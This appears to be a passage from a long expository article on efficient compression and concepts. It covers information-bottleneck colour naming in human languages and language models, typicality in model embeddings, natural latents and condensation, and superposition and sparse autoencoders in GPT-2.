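At low β, the words carry no information. As β rises, they first separate A from D, which differ most in sweetness, and only later clearly separate B from C.

The percentages come from a formula in which the best speaker uses word w for meaning m in proportion to q(w) · 2^(−β·D), where q(w) is how often she uses the word overall. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits needed when a code is based on the listener's beliefs after hearing w instead of the speaker's knowledge. At β = 4, "dax" leads the listener to expect a sweet apple with probability 0.68 and "wug" with probability 0.32. For kind B, where the true probability is 0.6, D is 0.02 bits for "dax"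 and 0.24 for "wug". With the difference of 0.22 multiplied by 4 in the exponent, the speaker is about 1.85 times as likely to choose "dax" as "wug", so she uses "dax" 65% of the time.

Inconsistent naming can therefore be efficient. At β = 4, where lower scores are better, a strict rule that A and B are "dax" and C and D are "wug" scores 1 − 4 × 0.19, or about 0.25, which is worse than the 0 for saying nothing useful. The soft rule in the table scores about −0.06, calculated from its unrounded complexity and accuracy. A speaker who uses both words for B lowers the complexity because her words carry less information about the kind of apple. Her utterances are no shorter, since she still says one of two words each time.

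With four words, each kind could have its own. Complexity would rise to 2 bits and accuracy to 0.28 bits, so the second bit of complexity would add only 0.09 bits of accuracy. IB counts the information in each use of a word but not the bits needed to store the vocabulary, which a two-part code would include.

### Colour naming in 111 languages

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested whether languages make this trade-off well. Most of its data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies each named 330 colour chips. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* gives an average of 24 speakers per language. The study also used American English data for the same chips.

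They represented the speaker's meaning as a bell-shaped distribution centred on the chip in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between similar colours corresponds to how different they look to people. The listener tries to reconstruct that distribution from the word. For each level of complexity, IB gives the highest accuracy that any naming system could achieve, and these limits form a curve.

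All 111 languages lay close to the curve, with β only slightly above 1, where extra complexity adds the most accuracy. This β is lower than in the orchard because almost everything a speaker knows about a chip is relevant to the listener. In a shorter paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), the average efficiency loss, roughly how much less accurate a language is than the best system, was 0.18. Under an older account, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, it was 0.70. The names people used also resembled those of the optimal systems, including the regions of colour where speakers were inconsistent.

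As β rises, the categories of the optimal systems split one after another, roughly in the order that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 for the growth of colour vocabularies, which begins with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. Some direct historical evidence also comes from Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. According to *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency*, its colour naming changed over four decades but stayed near the limit, which would be unlikely if the categories had drifted at random.

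*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the communication model used for colour to names for household objects and animals, where it also worked.

### Objections to the colour results

To test whether almost any sensible naming system would lie near the curve, Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted each language's categories around the range of hues, producing 39 variants per language. In 93% of the languages, the real system achieved a better trade-off than all its variants. The position of the categories therefore matters, but the variants keep each category's size and shape, so the test doesn't cover very different systems. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many efficient systems look unlike human ones, and that a process in which learners copy earlier speakers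 and also have to communicate narrows the range towards human systems.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived this from the naming data, which could have made the fit look better than it was. They therefore made the estimate from four fifths of the languages at a time and tested it on the rest, and the results hardly changed. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that in other domains researchers often have to choose the speaker's mental distributions ad hoc. Colour is an unusually favourable case because a model of colour perception already exists.

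Averaging over speakers can also mislead. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers named on average only 49% of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile received about eight different terms. With this much variation, the averaged system may not match any individual's, and a boundary can look soft because speakers disagree, even if each of them is consistent. The colour study shows that a community's pooled naming is efficient, but not that each speaker's naming is.

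Efficient naming may not depend on anything specific to people, either. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed naming systems with trade-offs much like those of human languages, but this depended on their using discrete symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient naming is a general property of discrete communication.

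Researchers also disagree about how languages become efficient. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes ease of learning and efficient communication as two leading explanations for patterns that all languages share. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) discusses an argument that learners favour only simplicity and that the pressure to be informative must therefore come from people using the language.

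### Colour naming by language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to choose an English colour term for each of the same 330 colours. The models received each colour as numerical coordinates or, if they could process images, as a coloured square. Many used simpler colour-naming systems than English speakers do. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English, and Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came closest, but Llama 3.3 did poorly despite having 70 billion parameters.

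A model could match English because it has read so much English. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore ran a second experiment with invented words. They assigned the words to the colours at random and showed a model a small sample of the pairs. In each round, the model labelled all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. In earlier experiments with people, random systems had become more regular and efficient through the same process.

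The same happened with the four models tested. Their systems came close to the IB limit after about four rounds. Only Gemini covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three ended with simpler systems. Gemini's final systems became less efficient when the researchers rotated them around the hues, but the results for the other models were less clear.

Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a learning bias towards efficient compression that goes beyond imitation. The prompt described the colours only as items with "features", but a model trained on web text may still recognise colour coordinates. A further experiment, with circles that varied in size and spoke angle, makes such recognition more plausible. Gemini did poorly when the circles were presented as pairs of numbers, and developed regular categories only when it was given images. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest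 that online text rarely links such numbers to anything people perceive, whereas it represents colours in many forms. So Gemini's efficient colour categories could depend partly on what it had learned about colour.

### Typical birds and word vectors

People don't treat all members of a category alike. Most consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, a difference called typicality. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models organise everyday categories as people do, using three classic sets of ratings:

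| Study | Items | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rosch, 1973 | 48 | 8 |
| Rosch, 1975 | 552 | 10 |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 | 449 | 18 |

The paper lists 1,049 items in 34 categories, although the category counts in its table add up to 36. Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models, including decoders, which predict the next token, and encoders such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word. They took each item's embedding, the vector a model uses to represent it, from either the model's input embedding table or a later layer. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories.

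The groups resembled the human ones more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the input embeddings and 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as models a hundred times larger. However, an appendix gives much lower scores for input embeddings. The highest is 0.29 and most decoders score below 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The claim that input embeddings match broad human categories is therefore less secure than the main text suggests.

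Shani and colleagues measured typicality by comparing each item's embedding with that of its category name. A typical bird such as "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The table shows how well closeness in the input embeddings matched human ratings, where 1 means the rankings were identical. Word2Vec is an older method that gives each word a single vector, and CLIP's text encoder learned to match captions with images.

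| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Input embeddings are a poor measure of what a decoder knows about birds. Llama's tokenizer splits the average item into 2.2 tokens, and averaging their embeddings represents the pieces before any layer has combined them. However, Shani and colleagues found no relation between tokenization and their results, and correlations with typicality were also mostly weak in later layers. They chose layers that separated categories well, though, so another layer might represent typicality better.

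Direct questions to models suggest that they know many of the typical examples of a category, but the results also support the view that their categories are sharper and less varied than people's. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 language models name one member of a category and compared the answers with those of US students from around 2004. The students had also given 92% of the models' answers, but the models almost never gave popular second choices. When asked for a fruit, 14% of the students said orange first, but only 3 of the 828 model answers were orange. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a classifier could tell emotion concepts apart much more easily from models' descriptions (scores of 0.63 to 0.80) than from people's (0.26).

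### Whether human categories are inefficient

Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a division C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from each item's embedding to the centre of its group).

The first term is the number of bits the group reveals about which item someone has in mind. It equals log₂|X| − (1/|X|) · Σ |c| log₂|c|, where |X| is the number of items and |c| is the size of each group. Eight items in two groups of four, for example, give 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The second term stands for lost meaning, and β was 1 in the main comparison. A lower L is better. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

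This formula measures lost meaning as distance in the model's own embedding space. For example, a model might place sparrow at 0, penguin at 4, trout at 5 and salmon at 6 on a line. Dividing them into birds and fish gives an average squared distance of 2.13, so L is 1 + 2.13 = 3.13. K-means puts the sparrow by itself and the penguin with the fish, so L is 0.81 + 0.50 = 1.31. L is lower for the k-means clusters because the model's embedding puts the penguin near the trout, which is no evidence that "bird" is an inefficient category for people.

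K-means is also designed to make the second term small, so the comparison sets clusters fitted to the measure against categories people formed for other reasons. Doubling every coordinate quadruples the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so β = 1 can weigh the terms differently in different models. Shani and colleagues examined how the balance between the terms changes with β, but this doesn't provide a human measure of lost meaning.

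The clusters may not be the model's concepts either. K-means puts each item in exactly one group and weights all dimensions of the embedding equally. A model could represent "bird" as a single direction, like the features that sparse autoencoders look for, and use it reliably even if birds don't form a compact cluster. The human categories have a similar problem because they are lists of items that people rated as good or bad examples, so the birds include a bat and the clothing includes a band-aid. Leaving the bat out of the birds makes a model's bird cluster more compact but reduces its agreement with the human category.

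Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept some inefficiency in exchange for flexible reasoning and generalisation. Across 13 models, they found no significant correlation between L and scores on a general knowledge test (r = −0.20). This shows that L doesn't predict that kind of ability, but it doesn't show that a higher L gives people more flexibility. In an appendix, they describe their measures as "one lens among many" and say they don't capture all of human abstraction.

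The two main studies measured lost meaning differently, which may be why they seem to disagree. Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found human categories close to optimal, used a model of human vision. Shani and colleagues had no outside measure of what matters, so they used the embeddings. Imel and Zaslavsky judged models and people by the same human colour space and found that the larger models often approached human efficiency. Many models compressed more than English speakers, but their simpler systems also preserved less information about the colours.

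A comparable test for birds and furniture would measure lost meaning independently of both the categories and the models, for example by testing how well people can predict an unfamiliar animal's properties from its category name. Researchers would have to choose the properties in advance, because they could otherwise make almost any set of categories look efficient by picking properties that suit it.

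## Hidden variables that different learners can share

The information bottleneck can be used to rate a vocabulary only after someone has chosen what the listener wants to know. It also does not settle whether two learners who make the same predictions must use the same concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that they need not, because theories can agree on every possible observation and still describe the world in different terms.

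Different learners' concepts often match in practice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can guarantee that another's concepts contain her own. They use "concept" to mean a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a learner posits to explain what observations share.

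### A topic behind the words

Suppose the topic of a three-word text is either animals or tools, chosen by a fair coin flip. Each word is then chosen with equal probability from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. "Cat dog cat" and "saw hammer saw" are possible texts, but "cat saw dog" is not.

Alice and Bob have both learned the exact probability of every pair of first and second words. Alice explains the pairs with a latent variable for the topic. The two words are independent given the topic. Once she knows that the text is about animals, seeing "cat" first doesn't help her predict the second word. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. The topic also satisfies redundancy, which means that either word alone determines the topic. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

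Bob has his own latent variable, which also makes the two words independent, though he may never have thought about topics. His variable must still determine Alice's. If some value of it allowed both topics, the first word could be "cat" and the second could be "saw", and since the words are independent given that value, "cat saw" would sometimes occur. It never does, and Bob's predictions are correct, so every value of his variable fixes the topic. Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy.

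They also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either the first word or the second as his latent variable, since each trivially makes the two words independent. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be a function of each word alone, which is the redundancy condition. If she instead uses the first word as her latent and Bob uses the topic, he can't tell whether her variable is "cat" or "dog".

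The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's variable may contain more than the topic. If both learners use natural latents, each determines the other, and the two variables differ only in their labels. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could lead many systems to the same variables. A system that can pass little information between its parts would tend towards the smallest mediator, and one that must work with missing inputs would track whatever is redundant. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

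### What approximation costs

The topic is an exact natural latent because the two words obey the strict constraint of always having the same topic. Exact natural latents exist only when the observations are independent given the value of such a constraint. Most correlated quantities don't obey one. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree nine days in ten. All four combinations of reports occur, so the only quantity that can be computed from either report alone is a constant, which doesn't explain the correlation. Alice could take the first station's report as her latent, and mediation would hold exactly, but someone who has only the second report would need another 0.47 bits on average to state it.

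Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors in both conditions. The redundancy error is the number of bits needed to state the latent after seeing one observation. The mediation error is the number of bits of dependence that remain between the observations once the latent is known. With two observations, the number of bits needed to state Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most

mediation error of Bob's latent + 2 × redundancy error of Alice's latent.

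In one worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's bias is unknown, with all values equally likely beforehand. Alice's latent is the majority result of the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, so the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. Bob's latent is the coin's bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. The bound is then about 0.12 bits. Calculating the bounded quantity directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

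The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500, because a single roll reveals little about the bias but either batch gives a good estimate. No finite number of rolls reveals the bias exactly, so Alice has to round it. If she rounds coarsely, either batch is usually enough to recover the rounded value, but some dependence between the batches remains. Finer rounding removes that dependence but makes the value harder to recover.

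Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is a gas in equilibrium in a closed container. Any fairly large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. The molecules move chaotically, so two chunks some distance apart should have little else in common. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the temperature to be an approximate natural latent, though they don't calculate the errors.

### Condensation

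A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many latent variables, each about a set of observations called its scope. In the three-word text, the topic has the scope {1, 2, 3}, and the choice between "cat" and "dog" for the first word has the scope {1}. The latents whose scope includes an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it.

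Demski (2025), in a review also called *Condensation*, compares this to an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of those questions. The aim is to minimise the total length of the notebooks fetched, regardless of how much is stored. For example, questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations. If a separate notebook on differential equations is tagged for both subjects, the clerk doesn't have to fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both. Library learning also stores shared material separately, but it minimises the length of everything stored, whereas condensation minimises what one has to read to answer each question.

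A three-word text contains 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table compares four ways of filing them:

- Shared topic: one file holds the topic for all three words, and each word has a file for its own bit.
- Whole words: each word has a file that includes its topic.
- Misfiled topic: the topic file has the scope {2, 3}, so the file for word 1 must include the topic as well.
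- One file: all 4 bits are together.

| Question | Bits in the answer | Shared topic | Whole words | Misfiled topic | One file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The second column gives the entropy of the answer, which is the lower limit for any way of filing. The shared topic file reaches this limit for every question, which makes it a perfect condensation. Every wasted bit in the other columns is either irrelevant to the question or a repeat of something in another file. The single file takes up the same space as the shared topic arrangement, but like a zip archive, it has to be read in full to recover one word. It lacks what *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls local relevance, which means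 that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

The topic is needed only because people ask questions about several words. If every question were about a single word, storing each word whole would work perfectly.

The score for a question A, a set of observations, is

sum over every latent Y whose scope overlaps A of H(Y | latents with wider scopes that contain Y's scope),

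where H is the entropy that remains once those other latents are known. This is the conditioned score. The condition is there because anyone who reads the file for word 1 also reads the topic file. If the file for word 1 contains "cat", it holds 2 bits by itself but adds only 1 to what the reader already has. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which would count both bits.

### When two condensations must agree

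Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper (current numbering; some discussions use different numbers) gives the conditions for a perfect condensation. Any single observation in a latent's scope must determine that latent. If neither of two latents' scopes contains the other, the two latents must be independent given the latents whose scopes contain both scopes. These conditions extend redundancy and mediation to a whole collection of latents.

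Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observations and assign the same probabilities to them. By Theorem 5.15, for any scope, Alice's latents with that scope or one containing it are together a function of Bob's, and vice versa.

The theorem has to include the wider scopes because learners can divide the information differently. For word 1, Alice might store whether the word comes first alphabetically within its topic, which separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw". Bob might separate "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Both use one bit and have perfect condensations, but Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's. Anyone who also knows the topic can translate between them.

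Perfect condensations are rare, so the more important result is Theorem 6.8, the objectivity theorem. It bounds the number of bits needed to state some of Alice's latents, given a chosen set of Bob's. The bound is a sum of two kinds of error: how far the relevant observations fall short of determining the latents, and how much dependence remains between latents that should be independent. A slightly larger set of Bob's latents can include information he stored at neighbouring scopes.

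*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a case, called almost perfect condensation, in which these errors should be small. It requires that there not be too many latents and that the independence conditions hold approximately. Each latent must also be almost determined by any sufficiently large set of observations from its scope, so a single observation no longer has to be enough.

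His example uses dice drawn from a bag, each with its own bias. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. A learner can infer a die's bias only from a large number of sums. The latents are the biases, and the scope of each is the set of sums its die contributed to.

How closely two such condensations match depends on how much the scopes within each one differ from one another. If both learners' scopes differ by enough observations, Alice's latents should correspond one to one with Bob's. If only Bob's scopes do, each of his latents should correspond to a group of hers. If neither learner's scopes do, each latent should still be determined by a small set of the other learner's latents. Eisenstat describes these results informally and gives no proofs.

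### Building each theory from the other

One can build a condensation directly from a natural latent by filing the latent at the scope of all the observations and each observation, whole, at its own scope. In the three-word text, this puts the topic in one file and "cat" in another. The conditioned score counts only the 1 bit that "cat" adds, so this arrangement scores as well as the shared topic arrangement in the table. If both of the natural latent's errors are at most ε, the score for any question is at most 2ε above the minimum.

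The reverse construction starts with a condensation and any group of observations, and collects every latent whose scope includes at least two members of the group. Given these latents, the observations are approximately independent. But the latents satisfy only a weaker form of redundancy, meaning that one can recover them from the group after leaving out any one observation, but not necessarily from each observation alone.

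Suppose that words 1 and 2 are either both singular or both plural, decided by a second coin, while word 3 is always singular. Grammatical number then has the scope {1, 2}, because either "cats" or "dogs" is enough to show that it is plural, but word 3 gives no information about it. The three words have no exact natural latent, since the topic alone doesn't make words 1 and 2 independent, and the topic combined with number can't be recovered from word 3. Condensation handles this case perfectly by storing the topic at {1, 2, 3} and the number at {1, 2}.

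If nearly all the information shared within a group is in latents whose scopes cover the whole group, those latents form an approximate natural latent in the original sense. The agreement theorem for natural latents is then a special case of the one for condensations.

### Observations that don't fit

Some observations have no perfect condensation. Suppose the first two observations are tosses of a fair coin and the third is whether they match. Any two of these are independent, so no informative latent can be recovered from each one separately. Each observation therefore needs its own file, and reading all three means reading 3 bits. But the third observation follows from the first two, so together they contain only 2 bits of information. Demski notes that in cases like this even an approximate condensation may not exist.

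It is unclear how often the world is like the three-word text and how often it is like the matching coins. Eisenstat says he would like examples that are less artificial than the dice, and visual scenes are one possible source. If each observation is the colour of one point, a latent for a tree's overall shape could have a wide scope, with latents for its branches below it. If a branch is small, the points elsewhere on the tree still reveal the overall shape. But if the branch makes up much of the tree, the shape is hard to recover without looking at the branch, and the two latents are no longer clearly separate. Points that are close together also reveal less than the same number of scattered points. Eisenstat considers measuring how well the observations cover an area instead of counting them, but he thinks many visual scenes would still fail the conditions.

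He also describes a random walk, in which each step moves one place left or right at random. In a walk of 1,000 steps, Alice might remember the position at step 500 and then at points that divide each half, while Bob starts with step 480. Either choice makes the parts of the walk between remembered positions independent. But the positions at steps 480 and 500 differ by 4 places or more about half the time, so neither determines the other exactly. A few of Bob's remembered positions should be enough to estimate each of Alice's well. Eisenstat leaves open whether one can prove more than this.

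Both theories also require the learners to assign the same probabilities to the same observations, which is a stricter condition than predicting equally well. Two weather forecasters can have the same success rate but be wrong on different days. The agreement theorems concern whether learners are consistent with each other, so learners that agree can still be wrong about the world. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues) makes a related distinction between representations that are consistent across training runs and those that match an unobserved ground truth.

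### Choosing the observations and finding the latents

Alice and Bob must divide their experience into observations before either theory applies, and how they divide it can change the result. A large chunk of gas is enough to estimate the temperature but a single molecule is not, so temperature is an approximate natural latent of chunks but not of molecules. For text, the observations could be word positions, phrases or whole sections, and each choice gives different possible scopes.

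Demski recommends treating the given variables as questions that someone wants to answer, partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. This makes it explicit that the latents depend on a purpose, as the information bottleneck does by specifying a quantity of interest. It also limits what the theorems can explain, because learners must already agree on some questions before they can agree on latents.

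Neither theory provides a method for finding the latents. Each added observation roughly doubles the number of possible scopes, so checking them all soon becomes impractical, as it did with helpers. Someone who already has candidate latents still needs a way to assign scopes to them, as was the case in an early attempt to score the features of the language model GPT-2. The condensation score is also a theoretical limit, and a real file may be longer. For example, a biased coin toss may have an entropy of half a bit, but a file for that toss alone takes at least one bit.

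Demski has two further doubts about condensation as a model of thinking. First, it ignores the work of computing an answer from the notebooks, however long that takes. Second, the rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial. Without this rule, one could store a separate compressed answer for every combination of questions and read no unnecessary bits. For the three-word text, the seven answers would take 19 bits to store instead of 4. Demski suggests penalizing both storage and reading, which might favour shared concepts without the tag rule.

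### Whether different minds must converge

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is much broader than the theorems, which only cover what happens if natural latents exist. The hypothesis is that they exist widely and that learners find them. According to it, a small amount of information about most parts of the physical world is enough to predict distant parts, people's everyday concepts largely correspond to that information, and many different kinds of mind would come to use the same concepts.

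One objection is that even the gas, its best example, depends on human choices. To define the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count them, and the laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. That choice is the less serious problem, because making all the cells finer adds the same constant to the entropy of every state and leaves the temperature unchanged. The choice of what to group matters more, because an observer who grouped the states differently might arrive at other variables. The theorem guarantees a translation between observers who study the same chunks of gas, but it doesn't guarantee that every observer will study chunks.

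Another objection is that temperature has no single physical basis. In an ideal gas it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is a reason not to define temperature as average kinetic energy, but temperature can still be a natural latent, because the mediation and redundancy conditions don't restrict what the latent is made of.

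Critics also doubt that theories at different scales fit together. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that what happens at the border between physical theories often needs an explanation that neither theory contains. For example, light with a very short wavelength can usually be treated as straight rays instead of waves. But where many rays meet, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a cup, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while the real pattern consists of fine wave fringes around the places where the rays meet. If concepts depend on scale in this way, collecting more data may produce a patchwork of concepts instead of a single shared set.

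Wentworth and Lorell make a limited claim about successive theories that largely survives this objection. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are related, any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. This guarantee doesn't cover the ray theory's wrong predictions near the bright curves, but it can cover the places where both theories are right. This would allow many local translations, but it wouldn't show that they all belong to one set of concepts.

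As evidence from AI, Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The networks' similar designs and training data could explain this more simply than the structure of reality does. They learned mostly from text and photographs that people made, about things that people found interesting. Defenders can reply that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures should lead to more convergence. Critics answer that people also designed the instruments that collect such data and decided what to measure.

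How long a translation between human and machine concepts stays reliable depends on which explanation is right. Concepts that match because of the structure of the world should still match when a system learns from very different data, but a match that exists because the system learned from people could disappear when its training changes. A useful test would be to train systems on data from different instruments and at different scales, then measure the mediation and redundancy errors of their latents on observations that all the systems can predict.

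## Features in a language model's activations

Researchers have to find a network's latent variables before they can compare them with a person's. GPT-2 small, an early language model that is still a common test case, represents each token in its residual stream as 768 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated properties of the text, such as being in French or being about law, so researchers can't simply read the properties off the individual numbers.

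A common hypothesis is that properties correspond to directions. In GPT-2, a direction is a list of 768 numbers. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions for the properties present, each multiplied by a strength. The network then stores each direction once in its weights and needs only a strength each time it uses that direction.

### More features than dimensions

In a space with 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This overlap causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up others. Interference is tolerable if few features are active at once.

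Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two features, each either on (1) or off (0), and a single number h to store them in. The network sets h to the first feature minus the second. To read the first feature, it replaces h with zero if h is negative, an operation called ReLU. To read the second, it applies ReLU to −h. This fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, the method fails in one case in 400. A network that stored only the first feature and always output "off" for the second would be wrong in one case in 20.

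The ReLU is essential, because the best linear formula for the first feature, 0.05 + h/2, explains only half of the variance, however rare the features are. It gives about 0.5 when only the first feature is on and about −0.5 when only the second is. Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, which is a formula of this kind, so a feature can be present even when its probe scores low.

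Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Each direction then has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two, which gives the following readings.

| Features that are on | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, while two active features are each recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no method of reading can distinguish this from no features being active.

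Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features f into fewer numbers and reconstruct it, with the error

‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²,

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of offsets. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the others if all of them were often active. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them and accepted some interference.

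A number that responds to two features isn't by itself evidence of superposition. In an activation with two numbers, for example, two features can have directions at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes. Both numbers then respond to both features, although the features don't interfere.

With many features, the small overlaps add up. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at least (d − m)/m on average. If GPT-2 had 25,000 features, this minimum would be about 32, or a typical overlap of 0.036 per pair. Suppose 65 features are active at strength 1 and the overlaps have random signs. The interference in each reading is then typically about 0.28, so a cut-off at 0.5 usually separates active from inactive features, but it would still count about 4% of the inactive features, nearly 1,000, as active.

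Better methods read all the features together by looking for a small set that explains the whole activation. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse solution need a number proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

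Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. For some families of logical tasks, a network needs more dimensions to compute all the answers than to store them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats interference among the weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one example.

### Sparse autoencoders

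In the toy networks, the researchers chose the features. In a real model, they have to estimate the directions from the activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually through a narrow middle layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a middle layer wider than the input, but only a few of its values are nonzero for any one token. Its equations are

z = ReLU(V·x + a)

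x̂ = W·z + c,

where x is the activation, z is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts V, W, a and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

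The SAE identifies each feature only by a number. To name a feature, researchers show a language model texts in which it is strong and texts in which it is weak, and ask the model to describe the difference. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list names such as "Arabic text", "economic inequality" and "Byzantine Empire" in *Position*. The "Byzantine Empire" feature is active on English, French and Spanish texts about the empire.

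### How many bits a sparse description takes

An SAE turns 768 numbers into a list of 25,000 or more, which hardly looks like compression. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that most of the list is zero, so one has to send only the active features. With L0 active features, a dictionary of D features and B bits for each strength, a description takes at most about

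L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature is meant, like the reference length r for a definition.

For one SAE trained on GPT-2, L0 was 65 and D was 25,000. A strength rounded to 8 bits needs only 7, because it is never negative. Since log₂ 25,000 is 14.6, a token takes 65 × 21.6, or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. (Activations can be negative, so the same precision would really take 8 bits each, or 6,144 in total.)

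The SAE reproduces 93% of the variance, while the direct description loses only what rounding removes. This difference matters a great deal to the comparison, which Ayonrinde and colleagues call slightly unfair. If the 768 numbers were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the theoretical minimum for describing them with a 7% error would be ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits each. That makes about 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's figure. The SAE's figure would be about 300 bits lower if its formula didn't unnecessarily encode the order in which the features are listed. So at equal accuracy, the SAE may still give the shorter description, but not one four times shorter.

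Real activations don't fit these assumptions and may compress further. *stefanhex's shortform* grouped activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This takes only one reference per token and explained 72–87% of the variance, whereas SAEs often explain over 90%. Comparing bit counts therefore means little unless the errors are the same.

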